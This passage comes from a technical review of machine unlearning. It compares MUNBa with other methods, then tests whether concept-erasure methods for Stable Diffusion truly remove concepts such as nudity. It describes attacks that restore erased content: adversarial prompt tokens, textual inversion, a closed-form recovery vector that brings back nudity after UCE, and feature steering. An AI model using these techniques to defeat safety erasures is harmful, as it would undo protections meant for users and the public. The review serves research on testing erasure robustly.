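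HAMU also failed when the forget set was fully random and the stopping rule was switched off. The version that enforces forgetting damaged the model, while the version that enforces preservation did not forget. These results do not necessarily show the limit of what optimisation can do, because Chen and colleagues judge the runs by how far the two losses move. A retrained reference labels about 95% of a random CIFAR-10 sample correctly, so the loss on the forget set should rise only slightly. By their measure, a model that behaved just like the reference would appear to have forgotten almost nothing.

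The same difficulty affects the whole approach. *Loss is Not Behavior* (2026) writes the usual objective as the retain loss minus $\rho$ times the training loss on the forget set. Retraining corresponds to $\rho = 0$, and any positive $\rho$ pushes the model away from the forget set, which retraining does not do. Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025) note in *Ascent Fails to Forget* that the forget and retain sets usually come from the same source. The sets are therefore statistically dependent, and a method cannot make a model worse on one without affecting the other. For random forget sets, they argue, lowering performance on the forget set inevitably harms test performance as well. In logistic regression, which is simple enough to analyse exactly, they found that combining descent on the retain set with ascent on the forget set can leave the model further from the retrained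 one than the original was.

Balancing the gradients better doesn't fix this, because the problem is what $\mathcal{L}_f$ rewards. MUNBa accepts any forgetting loss, including one with a lower bound, such as random labels, which cannot decrease without limit. But a model that fully minimised that loss would give wrong labels to pictures that the reference mostly gets right. On a random forget set, MUNBa therefore has to stop well before it fully minimises its forgetting loss, but its algorithm runs for a number of steps that the user sets in advance.

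## What the optimisation view reports on ResNet, CLIP and Stable Diffusion

Wu and Harandi tested MUNBa on all three kinds of model. Only their classifiers have a retrained reference model to match, so for CLIP and Stable Diffusion, success has to mean that the model rarely recognises or depicts the target and otherwise scores about as well as before.

### Classifiers

The face classifier, pre-trained on ImageNet, had to forget 10% of the 307 people in Celeb-HQ-307. After MUNBa it recognised none of their pictures, the same as the retrained reference, and the membership test classified all of those pictures as non-members. Its test accuracy was 87.24%, against 87.02% for the reference. Its average gap from the reference was 0.10, the smallest of the nine methods that Wu and Harandi compared. Scissorhands had a gap of 0.39 and SalUn 0.60. Fine-tuning had a gap of 49.06 and made the classifier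 forget almost none of the people.

Scissorhands and SalUn also forgot more than 99% of the pictures. MUNBa's lead over Scissorhands comes almost entirely from test accuracy, where Scissorhands fell 1.5 points short of the reference. SalUn fell 1.3 points short but still recognised 0.94% of the forgotten pictures, which puts it third. These test accuracies have standard deviations of 0.4 to 1.1 points, so MUNBa's lead is plausible but not large.

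Forgetting a random tenth of CIFAR-10 is a harder test, because the reference still labels most of the forgotten images correctly, so a method's accuracy on them can be too high or too low. MUNBa again had the smallest gap, 0.97, followed by SalUn with 1.24. Fine-tuning had a gap of 2.78. The table shows the components of two of these gaps.

| CIFAR-10, 10% to forget (Wu and Harandi) | Reference | Fine-tuning | Distance | MUNBa | Distance |
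|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget accuracy | 94.81 | 97.82 | 3.01 | 94.99 | 0.18 |
| Test accuracy | 94.26 | 93.58 | 0.68 | 93.12 | 1.14 |
| Retain accuracy | 100.00 | 99.70 | 0.30 | 98.09 | 1.91 |
| Membership inference | 13.05 | 5.92 | 7.13 | 13.68 | 0.63 |

$$\text{Fine-tuning: } \frac{3.01 + 0.68 + 0.30 + 7.13}{4} = 2.78 \qquad \text{MUNBa: } \frac{0.18 + 1.14 + 1.91 + 0.63}{4} = 0.97$$

Membership inference supplies 7.13 of fine-tuning's 11.12 points, or 64%. On both measures of usefulness, test and retain accuracy, fine-tuning is closer to the reference than MUNBa, which lost almost two points on images it was supposed to keep. Averaging only the three accuracies would put fine-tuning at 1.33 and MUNBa at 1.08, with Scissorhands ahead of both at 1.00 and SalUn behind them at 1.64. (The printed gap for $\ell_1$-sparse, 2.19, doesn't follow from its four scores, which give 2.62. It stays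 in fourth place either way.)

Counting membership makes MUNBa's lead over fine-tuning depend on how the fine-tuning was run, though it is reasonable to count it, since a deleted picture that can still be identified as training data has left a trace in the model. *Learning to Unlearn while Retaining* (2025), which proposes another remedy for conflicting gradients, gives identical scores for the retrained reference but a membership score of 3.01 for fine-tuning, which makes the gap 3.74. The SalUn experiments described earlier give a gap of 3.78. The learning rate may explain the difference, because Wu and Harandi list a range of 0.001 to 0.01 for fine-tuning but 0.0001 to 0.1 for SalUn and MUNBa.

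So the gap for the same simple method varies by a whole point between papers, nearly four times MUNBa's lead of 0.27 over SalUn. SalUn's gap seems steadier, since Bai and colleagues measured 1.21. They compared their variant with SalUn seed by seed and found a small improvement, with a p-value of 0.034. Wu and Harandi report means and standard deviations but no paired comparison, which would have been a better test of the 0.27 difference.

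MUNBa loses its lead when the forget set grows to half of CIFAR-10. Its gap rises to 5.18, against 2.18 for SalUn, and five of the eight rival methods come closer to the reference. MUNBa and SalUn differ by less than one point on each accuracy measure, but they differ widely on membership inference, where the reference scores 19.13%, SalUn 19.30% and MUNBa 31.01%. MUNBa has made the forgotten images look much less familiar to the model than images it has never seen. One would expect this from a method that gives forgetting an equal share in every step, for a number of steps fixed in advance, but Wu and Harandi did not test that explanation. MUNBa did better when the face classifier had to forget half of its identities, with a gap of 0.97, though Scissorhands had a smaller gap of 0.51.

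MUNBa also ranks behind $\ell_1$-sparse on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs from which the classifier had to forget one class. Both methods brought forget accuracy to zero and the membership score to 100%, but MUNBa's average gap is 1.40 and $\ell_1$-sparse's is 0.77. MUNBa's gap is larger because its test accuracy was 95.75%, compared with the reference's 92.36%, and the average gap counts any difference from the reference as an error, even an improvement. The reference labelled only 97.81% of its own training images correctly, so it probably needed more training, and MUNBa's unlearning process included some.

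### CLIP and the breeds it forgot

For CLIP, Wu and Harandi used Oxford Pets, which contains photographs of 37 cat and dog breeds. They ran each method for five epochs (passes through the data) with captions of the form "A photo of a [breed], a type of pet". They changed only the image encoder in the main experiment, then repeated it in the supplement with only the text encoder. They measured CLIP's general ability by its zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, leaving out the classes that overlap with the pets.

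Each cell below gives forget accuracy first and ImageNet accuracy second, in per cent.

| Method (Wu and Harandi) | Image encoder, one breed | Image encoder, three breeds | Text encoder, one breed | Text encoder, three breeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 52.19 / 60.09 | 73.39 / 60.09 | 52.19 / 60.09 | 73.39 / 60.09 |
| Fine-tuning | 2.50 / 56.07 | 37.81 / 53.90 | 0.00 / 59.32 | 25.94 / 59.40 |
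| SalUn | 4.69 / 59.94 | 38.59 / 58.92 | 0.31 / 37.54 | 28.07 / 58.99 |
| Scissorhands | 0.00 / 37.97 | 24.69 / 33.38 | 0.00 / 11.87 | 29.22 / 44.95 |
| MUNBa | 2.50 / 59.36 | 32.50 / 58.23 | 0.00 / 58.07 | 25.42 / 57.25 |

MUNBa performs very well when it has to remove one breed from the image encoder. Forget accuracy falls from 52.19% to 2.50%, while ImageNet accuracy drops only from 60.09% to 59.36%. Scissorhands forgets the breed completely but reduces ImageNet accuracy to 37.97%. Wu and Harandi suspect that its first stage destroys knowledge that CLIP also uses for much else.

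The bargaining contributes little to the forgetting, though. Plain fine-tuning also reached 2.50%, even though it never uses the forgotten breed and has no forgetting loss. Presumably training on the other 36 breeds is enough, because it teaches CLIP to match pet photographs with breed names. MUNBa also trains on those breeds, and it raised CLIP's accuracy on them from 78.37% to 99.66% on training images and from 79.07% to 94.99% on test images. MUNBa thus made CLIP much better at classifying the remaining breeds rather than preserving its original performance.

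CLIP's forget accuracy can fall almost to zero while the match between the photographs and the old breed name weakens only moderately, because CLIP mislabels a photograph as soon as one wrong breed's phrase matches it better than the right one. Wu and Harandi report that the similarity between the forgotten breed's photographs and their captions fell from 31.93 to 27.60, while for the retained breeds it rose from 32.41 to 34.35.

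MUNBa's advantage over fine-tuning is higher ImageNet accuracy, by 3.3 points when the image encoder forgets one breed and by 4.3 points when it forgets three. SalUn preserves ImageNet accuracy slightly better than MUNBa but gains less on the retained pets, with a test accuracy of 82.93% for one breed, compared with MUNBa's 94.99%.

Three breeds proved much harder to remove than one. After MUNBa, CLIP still recognised 32.50% of their photographs, down from 73.39%. Only Scissorhands went lower, and it lost almost half of CLIP's ImageNet accuracy. The single-breed results also depend on the breed, because the original CLIP's accuracy on the chosen class has a standard deviation of nearly 20 points. Without a retrained CLIP, nobody knows how low forget accuracy should go, because a model that had never seen a breed might still recognise some of its photographs from a descriptive name.

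The order reversed when the methods changed the text encoder instead. Fine-tuning made CLIP forget a single breed completely and kept ImageNet accuracy at 59.32%, compared with 58.07% for MUNBa. With three breeds, CLIP still recognised about a quarter of the photographs after either method, and fine-tuning kept ImageNet accuracy two points higher. MUNBa was about one point better on test images of the retained pets in each case. SalUn, which had protected ImageNet accuracy best in the image encoder, lowered it by more than 22 points when removing one breed from the text encoder. The evidence for careful balancing in CLIP therefore comes mainly from the image encoder.

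### Putting the unlearned text encoder into Stable Diffusion

Wu and Harandi also replaced the CLIP text encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4 with one that had forgotten a breed. They generated 100 pictures per class with the prompt "an image of [breed]" and labelled them with a separate classifier, which was about 94% accurate on real Oxford Pets photographs. The classifier assigned none of the pictures to the forgotten breed. The FID between 1,000 training photographs and the generated pictures was about 2.94.

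This suggests that unlearning in CLIP can carry over to a larger system without any change to the U-Net. Zero out of 100 is still compatible with a true rate of up to 3.6%, and the supplement shows two pictures in which the forgetting failed. The U-Net kept all its weights, so the replacement changed the link from the breed's name to the picture. The new encoder also led the model to draw the cat for "A photo of Persian", where the original model drew a rug, presumably because the encoder had just trained on captions that call a Persian a type of pet.

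### Ten objects and one attack

In their first test of unlearning directly in Stable Diffusion 1.4, Wu and Harandi erased each of the ten Imagenette classes in turn. They compared MUNBa with SalUn and with Gandikota and colleagues' ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), which trains the U-Net to steer away from the unwanted prompt. They took the results for both of those methods from the original SalUn experiments.

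| Imagenette, average over ten classes (Wu and Harandi) | Unlearning accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 99.40% | 1.49 |
| SalUn | 99.82% | 1.22 |
| MUNBa | 99.94% | 1.20 |

All three methods score so close to 100% that the test can hardly distinguish them. SalUn reached 100% on seven of the ten classes and MUNBa on four. MUNBa has the higher average almost entirely because of golf balls, where it scored 99.90% and SalUn scored 98.80%. SalUn and MUNBa each have the lower FID on five classes, and SalUn would have the better average if the tench (a fish) were excluded. The prompts were also as simple as possible, so the result covers little more than direct requests for "an image of" the object.

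Nudity is harder to remove, because many prompts can lead to it without naming it. The forget set contained about 400 pictures generated with the prompts "nudity", "naked", "erotic" and "sexual", and the retain set contained about 400 pictures of "a person wearing clothes". Wu and Harandi then generated 1,000 new pictures with the same four forget prompts. NudeNet detected a total of 3,632 body parts for the unedited model, including armpits, bellies and feet. The total was 12 for ESD, 4 for SalUn and 1 (an armpit) for MUNBa. Because the test reused the prompts from the forget set, the results show little about other wording. On the more varied I2P prompts, SalUn produced slightly less nudity than MUNBa.

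MUNBa's advantage over SalUn lies in the quality of its other pictures and in its resistance to attack. UnlearnDiffAtk puts five tokens in front of each of the 142 prompts and adjusts them over 40 rounds. With $\theta_o$ as the original weights, $\theta$ as the unlearned ones and $k$ as the number of tokens it may change, Wu and Harandi write the search for an adversarial prompt $c'$ as

$$\min_{\|c' - c\|_0 \le k} \; \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c', t) - \epsilon_{\theta_o}(z_t, c, t)\big\|^2.$$

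The attacker looks for a slightly altered prompt that makes the unlearned model predict the same noise as the original model did for the unaltered prompt. If the two predictions agree at every step, the models produce the same image. The added tokens are usually gibberish. In one printed example, they also displace the end of the prompt, which includes the words "no nudity".

The table turns the attack success rates into numbers of prompts. Selective Amnesia is an erasure method based on continual learning.

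| Nudity erasure (rates from Wu and Harandi) | FID | CLIP score | Successful attacks out of 142 | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 15.97 | 31.32 | 142 | 100% | |
| ESD | 15.76 | 30.33 | 104 | 73.24% | 65.4–79.8% |
| Selective Amnesia | 25.58 | 31.03 | 69 | 48.59% | 40.5–56.7% |
| Scissorhands | 19.45 | 30.73 | 51 | 35.92% | 28.5–44.1% |
| SalUn | 25.06 | 28.91 | 16 | 11.27% | 7.1–17.5% |
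| MUNBa | 15.92 | 30.43 | 5 | 3.52% | 1.5–8.0% |

The intervals are Wilson intervals, which suit small counts better than the usual "plus or minus two standard errors". For a success rate $\hat p$ in $n$ attempts and $z = 1.96$, the limits are

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

With $\hat p = 5/142$, the interval runs from 1.5% to 8.0%. The gap from ESD is far too large to be chance. MUNBa and SalUn are 11 prompts apart, and their intervals overlap slightly, but a 95% interval for the difference between their rates runs from 1.6 to 14.3 percentage points. This calculation treats the two sets of attempts as independent, but both models faced the same prompts, so comparing results prompt by prompt would be more exact. MUNBa probably resists this attack better than SalUn, but 142 prompts are too few to estimate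 the margin precisely.

The intervals cover the choice of prompts but not the training of the unlearned model, and Wu and Harandi give no spread over repeated runs for Stable Diffusion. They tried only one attack on one concept. Results might differ for a style or an object, and textual inversion might succeed more often. Oddly, SalUn left slightly less nudity than MUNBa on ordinary prompts, but the attack succeeded against it more often. Producing fewer unwanted pictures in normal use evidently does not guarantee more robustness, and neither the bargaining rule nor its theory explains why MUNBa does better than SalUn under attack but not on ordinary prompts.

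MUNBa differs more clearly from SalUn on image quality. Its FID of 15.92 is practically the same as the unedited model's 15.97, while SalUn's is 25.06. ESD's FID is slightly lower than the unedited model's and MUNBa's, so differences of a tenth or two mean nothing here. MUNBa's images match their captions slightly less well than the unedited model's, with a CLIP score of 30.43 compared with 31.32, and Selective Amnesia and Scissorhands score higher than MUNBa. Still, MUNBa is the only method in the table that combines a low attack success rate with an unchanged FID. This is the best single result for the first view, since ESD preserved image quality but wasn't robust to attacks, and SalUn's robustness came with worse images.

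### The missing comparison and the later ones

It is unclear how much of this success comes from the bargaining, because none of Wu and Harandi's results tables includes a fixed weighted sum of the two gradients. Comparisons with SalUn and Scissorhands cannot isolate the effect of bargaining, because those methods differ from MUNBa in which weights they change as well as in how they combine the gradients. A run with MUNBa's losses, data and number of steps but fixed coefficients would have isolated it.

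Wu and Harandi acknowledge that MUNBa is slower than some competing methods and sometimes fails, and their supplement includes images in which nudity remained. They also acknowledge that most unlearning methods still have an obvious effect on the concepts that should stay. They assume access to the retain set, though they argue that substitute or synthetic data could replace it. They warn that someone could use unlearning to delete important information from a model and distort its decisions.

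Other researchers have since used MUNBa as a baseline, for example in *On the Plasticity Collapse in Continual Machine Unlearning* (2026), which studies repeated deletions. In *Forget or Fine-tune?*, Santana and Cordeiro (2026) used it to repair classifiers that had been trained on wrongly labelled pictures. The forget set is the mislabelled data, and a method succeeds if it raises test accuracy. They compared MUNBa with gradient ascent, fine-tuning, random labelling and SalUn on ResNet-18, running each for ten epochs and repeating every CIFAR experiment three times. They ran no membership test, so their results concern only usefulness.

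MUNBa was clearly ahead in one setting, CIFAR-10 with random labels on 80% of the images, where it reached a test accuracy of 79.73%, against 76.79% for fine-tuning, 76.19% for SalUn and 76.07% for random labelling. On CIFAR-100, its lead over fine-tuning at the same noise level was within one standard deviation. When 40% of the labels were replaced by those of similar classes, a mistake people might make, fine-tuning reached 92.79% and MUNBa 92.19%, both close to the 93.27% of a model retrained without the bad labels. When the errors depended on the individual picture, random labelling and SalUn were the most reliable.

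Wrong labels may explain why MUNBa succeeded with so large a forget set but did poorly on half of CIFAR-10. If a picture of a cat is labelled "truck", raising the loss on that label makes the model less likely to call cats trucks, so forgetting should improve its accuracy. With correct labels, the same step makes the model less likely to give the right answer. This explanation is a guess, because Santana and Cordeiro did not measure the angle between the gradients for forgetting and for preserving performance.

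They also found a case in which the retrained reference is a bad target. They replaced 30% of the CIFAR-10 training images with CIFAR-100 images that had random CIFAR-10 labels. The model trained on everything scored 95.11%, but the one retrained without the CIFAR-100 images scored 93.77%, so a method that imitated retraining perfectly would have made the classifier worse. The retrained model perhaps scored lower because a network can learn something about images even from badly labelled photographs. Gradient ascent at a very low learning rate was the best unlearning method, at 95.03%, because it hardly changed the model. MUNBa scored 92.68%.

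The most realistic test used Food-101N, a set of 310,009 pictures of food, about a fifth of them mislabelled. The uncorrected model was 71.30% accurate and the retrained one 74.19%.

| Food-101N (Santana and Cordeiro) | Test accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 74.19% | 422 |
| Random labelling | 73.10% | 41 |
| SalUn | 72.86% | 45 |
| Fine-tuning | 72.84% | 36 |
| MUNBa | 72.75% | 91 |
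| Gradient ascent | 71.19% | 9 |

All the unlearning methods except gradient ascent are within 0.35 points of one another, and each result comes from a single run, so their ranking isn't meaningful. The difference in time is harder to dismiss, because MUNBa took two and a half times as long as fine-tuning for the same accuracy.

The comparison may be somewhat unfair to MUNBa. Santana and Cordeiro used batches of only 16 images on Food-101N, and Wu and Harandi had warned that very small batches can destabilise their method. On the CIFAR sets, Santana and Cordeiro ran MUNBa with the learning rate from SalUn's protocol, 0.013, and did not tune it for any kind of noise. MUNBa's update always has the same length, so the learning rate alone determines how far each step moves the weights, and a rate that suits SalUn may not suit MUNBa.

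## Second view: unlearned models hide what they know

MUNBa's best results on Stable Diffusion all concern the images generated after unlearning. On the second view, such results cannot show that a model has lost anything. An image depends on the input as well as the weights, so a model may score low on a set of prompts because it can no longer generate the target, or only because those prompts don't elicit it. In the second case, the information about the target that remains in the model is its residual knowledge.

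The argument rests partly on the fact that nobody can test every input, but also on evidence that erased knowledge can remain in the model. Many erasure methods change the part of the generator that handles the prompt but leave the part that produces the image unchanged. In an extreme case, Wu and Harandi replaced the text encoder and left the U-Net untouched. Similarly, a linear probe may still separate a class that a classifier's final layer no longer predicts. Researchers have repeatedly recovered erased concepts, often without changing any weights. A little fine-tuning makes recovery easier still, as *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) found for six erasure methods.

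### Avoiding a concept and removing it

The fullest test of this view is *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, which Kevin Lu and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. (Two of them, Rohit Gandikota and David Bau, had helped to create two of the methods it tests.) The study distinguishes two ways in which a generator might stop depicting something. Bayes' rule is a convenient way to write down the difference. For a picture $x$ and a prompt $c$,

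$$p(x \mid c) \;\propto\; p(x)\, p(c \mid x).$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability that the model generates the picture without any prompt, and $p(c \mid x)$ measures how well the prompt fits the picture.

Guidance-based avoidance changes the second factor. The word "church" no longer steers the model towards churches, but the model is as likely as ever to generate one without a prompt. Destruction-based removal lowers $p(x)$ for pictures of churches, so prompts and other kinds of steering are unlikely to produce one. Nobody can read $p(x)$ directly from Stable Diffusion's weights, so Lu and colleagues infer the mechanism from how an erased model behaves when they approach the concept from different directions. They also warn that the distinction is not absolute.

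### How four erasure methods work

ESD starts from an aim that looks like removal. With $\theta_o$ for the original weights and $s$ for the strength of the erasure, Gandikota and colleagues want a model that satisfies

$$p_\theta(x) \;\propto\; \frac{p_{\theta_o}(x)}{p_{\theta_o}(c \mid x)^{s}},$$

so that a picture becomes less likely the better the concept's name describes it. They translate this into a target for the U-Net's noise prediction:

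$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) \;\leftarrow\; \epsilon_{\theta_o}(z_t, t) - s\big[\epsilon_{\theta_o}(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\theta_o}(z_t, t)\big].$$

The bracket is the direction that classifier-free guidance amplifies, and the minus sign reverses it. But the left-hand side is the prediction *with* the prompt $c$, and the equation sets no target for the prediction without a prompt. The training therefore mainly teaches the U-Net to steer away from churches when the prompt names one, which is closer to avoidance than to the removal the derivation starts from.

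ESD has two versions. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, and its creators recommend it for erasing a named artist's style because it interferes little with other styles. ESD-u, which they recommend for nudity, trains the other layers of the U-Net. One would expect ESD-u to remove a concept more thoroughly, although its training examples also include the concept's name.

Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors*, tested how far ESD's effect extends. They optimised prompt vectors to produce Van Gogh's style while holding them at chosen distances from the vector for his name. The erased model still generated the style at most of these distances, so ESD had blocked only a small neighbourhood around the name.

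UCE is a purer case of avoidance. Each cross-attention layer has two matrices, $W_k$ and $W_v$, that convert the prompt's vectors into the quantities the U-Net works with. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, replace these matrices in a single calculation, with no training. The user names an unwanted phrase $c$, a substitute $c^*$ (such as "art" for a painter's name, or an empty prompt for nudity) and a set $P$ of phrases to preserve. In a version with an added penalty on large changes, the new matrix $W$ minimises

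$$\|Wc - W_o c^*\|^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_{d \in P} \|Wd - W_o d\|^2 + \lambda_2 \|W - W_o\|_F^2.$$

After the edit, the unwanted phrase has roughly the effect that the substitute used to have. The rest of the U-Net, including everything that turns those quantities into a picture, is unchanged. The calculation takes little compute and is fairly precise. With 100 artists erased at once, the FID on COCO-30K was 15.09, compared with 14.49 for the original model, but with 500 it rose to 72.40.

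A small example shows why the old behaviour survives. Let $W_o$ be the $2 \times 2$ identity matrix, $c = (1, 0)$ and $c^* = (0, 1)$. Preserve $c^*$ as well, and set both $\lambda$s to 0.1. The solution is

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1/11 & 0 \\ 10/11 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The unwanted input $(1, 0)$ now gives about $(0.09, 0.91)$, close to the substitute. But the input $(11, -10)$ gives exactly $(1, 0)$, the output that the unwanted phrase had before the edit. The edit has moved the concept to a different input, about fifteen times as far from the origin as the old one, where there may be no ordinary words.

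Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, carried out this search on a real generator. They looked for the vector $c'$ that best reproduces the old outputs across all the edited matrices at once:

$$c' = \Big(\sum_i W_i^{\text{new}\top} W_i^{\text{new}}\Big)^{-1} \Big(\sum_i W_i^{\text{new}\top} W_i^{\text{old}}\Big)\, c.$$

After UCE erased nudity, the model produced landscapes and other unrelated pictures for the word "nudity", but it produced nudes again when given $c'$. Calculating $c'$ required only the old and new matrices and the original word, without any pictures of naked people.

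RECE uses this search as a defence. It computes $c'$, erases it as UCE would, and repeats the process for a few rounds. Erasing the exact $c'$ badly damaged unrelated pictures, so RECE adds a penalty that keeps the vector short. On the I2P prompts, NudeNet detected 646 exposed body parts for the unedited model, 186 after UCE and 66 after RECE. RECE blocks more of the routes to the concept than UCE does, but it edits the same matrices and does not change the layers that draw the image.

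Task-vector erasure works the other way round. Pham and colleagues first fine-tune the generator to produce the unwanted concept whatever the prompt, which gives weights $\theta_{\text{ft}}$. The task vector is the resulting change in the weights, and they subtract a multiple of it from the original:

$$\theta = \theta_o - \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_o).$$

Because the fine-tuning ignored the prompt, the subtraction should remove the concept by making it less likely under every prompt. They checked this on a toy generator of handwritten digits whose "prompt" is a vector of only eight numbers, few enough to search the whole prompt space on a grid. With three values per number, for example, the grid has $3^8 = 6{,}561$ prompts. One version of the model had learned to draw other digits in response to the prompt for zero, but the search still found prompts that produced zeros with high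 probability. Subtracting the task vector reduced that probability at every grid resolution they tried. This is only an analogy for Stable Diffusion, whose prompts can't be searched exhaustively, and a large $\alpha$ also damages the rest of the model.

### Seven methods under the same probes

Lu and colleagues erased 13 concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one per model. Ten were the Imagenette objects and three were the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol. They used UCE, RECE, task vectors, gradient ascent, the two versions of ESD, and STEREO, a method that searches for adversarial inputs during training and erases those too. They generated over 100,000 pictures in all.

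The first probes were UnlearnDiffAtk and textual inversion, which was fitted to 100 images of each concept over 3,000 steps. Another probe, diffusion completion, needs no search. The original model runs the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps, and the erased model runs the rest.

The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a ResNet-50 classifier's top prediction was the erased object. The last column gives the same score for objects that the method should have left alone. The figures exclude the three styles.

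| Method (Lu and colleagues) | Direct prompt | UnlearnDiffAtk | Textual inversion | Completion from step 5 | Completion from step 10 | Unrelated objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 6.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 52.2 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 10.3 | 6.2 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 3.7 | 6.3 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 52.8 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 16.6 | 31.8 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 70.4 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 7.2 | 58.2 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 71.7 |
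| ESD-x | 3.6 | 21.0 | 65.9 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 71.3 |
| UCE | 4.4 | 26.8 | 71.2 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 75.0 |

All the methods score below 5% with direct prompts, but with textual inversion their scores differ by up to about 70 points. UCE's score rises from 4.4% to 71.2%. The three methods that edit only the cross-attention layers are the easiest to reverse. ESD-u is the next easiest, as expected for a method that trains deeper layers but uses examples that still name the concept.

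RECE looks robust on UnlearnDiffAtk, at 7.2%, but textual inversion recovers the object in 58.2% of pictures. This matters for the first view because it means MUNBa's low score on UnlearnDiffAtk doesn't show how it would do under the other probes, which Lu and colleagues did not run on MUNBa or SalUn.

Gradient ascent, task vectors and STEREO all keep textual inversion's success rate below 7%. They also do worst on unrelated objects, with STEREO at 52.8% against UCE's 75.0%. Lowering $p(x)$ would produce this pattern, because pictures of a church have much in common with pictures of other things. General damage to the generator could also produce it, by making everything less recognisable, including the target. Gradient ascent's scores support the first explanation, at least in part, because its model still draws about half of the unrelated objects recognisably but almost never the erased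 one.

STEREO and task vectors perform almost equally under textual inversion, but they differ when the unlearned model completes an image the original model started. When it takes over at step 10, the erased concept returns in 21.2% of images with STEREO and 6.1% with the task vector. At step 5, STEREO's rate is only 3.2%. So STEREO blocks most attempts to recover the concept through the prompt, but its model can still finish a church once the original model has sketched one.

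The study also tracked what the models draw in place of the erased concept as erasure gets stronger. With gradient ascent and task vectors, the pictures decay gradually and drift towards one neighbouring concept, as one would expect if the concept had been weakened. With ESD, they switch more abruptly and become varied, much like pictures generated without a prompt, which is what one would expect if the prompt had been redirected. Lu and colleagues interpret the overall results as showing that most existing methods rely on avoidance.

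### Whether a probe finds knowledge or supplies it

Some of the probes that the second view depends on reveal much of the answer to the model, and inpainting reveals the most. The tester blanks out a 225 by 225 pixel square in the middle of a 512 by 512 picture and asks the erased model to fill it in, so more than 80% of the original remains visible. The unedited model scores 77.7% on this probe, and the seven erased models score up to 69.1%. Even the lowest of them, gradient ascent, scores 61.7%. The classifier apparently looks at the whole picture, and much of what it recognises must be the untouched border.

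The CLIP scores for inpainting are more informative, because Lu and colleagues computed them on the filled-in square alone. The unedited model scores 29.5, UCE 26.9, gradient ascent 24.8 and STEREO 22.7. UCE thus recovers more of the object than STEREO, but the standard deviations are around 3, and none of the erased models matches the original.

Completion has the same weakness to a lesser degree, since the early steps determine much of a picture's layout. Gradient ascent serves as a rough control. The model unlearned with gradient ascent starts from the same ten steps by the original model, but it produces a recognisable object only 3.2% of the time, compared with 62.1% for the UCE model. The UCE model's own abilities must therefore explain part of its result.

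Textual inversion is harder to judge. Its inventors designed it to teach a frozen generator something new from a user's own photographs, and Pham and colleagues describe it as "injecting" a concept into the model's vocabulary. A vector fitted to 100 pictures of churches may therefore produce a church by combining towers, crosses and arched windows, which erasure was never meant to remove. The right control would be a generator that had never been trained on churches, but none exists for Stable Diffusion. If textual inversion also produced churches in that model 60% of the time, a score of 71.2% would be weak evidence of failed erasure.

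Adding noise is the probe that comes closest to supplying no information of its own. The standard sampler is deterministic once generation has begun, but one setting mixes fresh random noise into every step. Lu and colleagues raised this setting above its usual maximum and kept the original prompt.

| Erased object recognised, % (Lu and colleagues) | ESD-u | ESD-x | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random sampling | 13.8 | 20.6 | 18.3 |
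| Extra noise, best of 24 pictures | 27.7 | 30.7 | 21.9 |

The second row overstates the probe's effect. It counts only the best of 24 pictures per prompt, each made with different noise settings and scored by CLIP for closeness to the concept. Picking the best of 24 would raise the rate even if the extra noise did nothing, and for UCE the gain is still only 3.6 points. The first row is arguably more striking. Ordinary random sampling, a setting any user might choose with no attack in mind, already brings the erased object back in roughly one in seven to one in five pictures, while the direct tests in the earlier table put the rate below 5% for all three methods.

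Another line of work uses no text. A tester takes a picture of the erased concept and runs the diffusion process backwards to find the starting noise from which the erased model would regenerate the picture. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024) reports that, for every erasure method it tested, the erased model could reproduce the concept this way from starting noise that was reasonably likely to occur. In *ErasureBench* (2026), a benchmark that includes this kind of test, the concept returned more than half the time for nearly all categories when the tester had access to the erased model.

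*TINA+* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) weakened this evidence with a control. An unconstrained search could make even a randomly initialised diffusion model, which has learned nothing, reconstruct the target picture, because the search had encoded the picture in the model's input. *TINA+* then added a penalty on paths through the latent space that ordinary diffusion would not follow, which suppressed these false positives. The restricted search still recovered concepts from models edited by twelve different erasure methods. This supports the second view much better than an unrestricted reconstruction does, but the conclusion depends on whether the penalty rules out every way of encoding the picture in the input.

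Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, intervene inside the U-Net instead. They use sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of "features". They compare prompts that differ only in the target, such as the same scene with a cat or a dog, and find the features whose response to that difference shrank after the erasure. They then add a fixed amount of a few dozen such features back to the activations while the edited model generates new scenes from ordinary prompts. As a control, they add the same amounts of randomly chosen features.

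After UCE, this brought cats back in 76% of pictures, bicycles in 100%, trucks in 62% and fire hydrants in 92%, while the random control never exceeded 4%. Nudity returned in 59%, against 5% for the control. ESD-x and ESD-u differed in the expected direction on some objects. Cats returned in 74% of pictures after ESD-x and 10% after ESD-u, and fire hydrants in 69% and 18%, but bicycles returned every time after both.

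Most styles did not return. Monet's appeared in no pictures after any of the six erasure methods that Shi and colleagues tested, and Van Gogh's appeared in at most 15%. Seurat's returned in 78% of pictures after UCE. So the claim that erased models hide everything is too broad, unless the probe missed the right features for Monet, which a failed probe cannot rule out.

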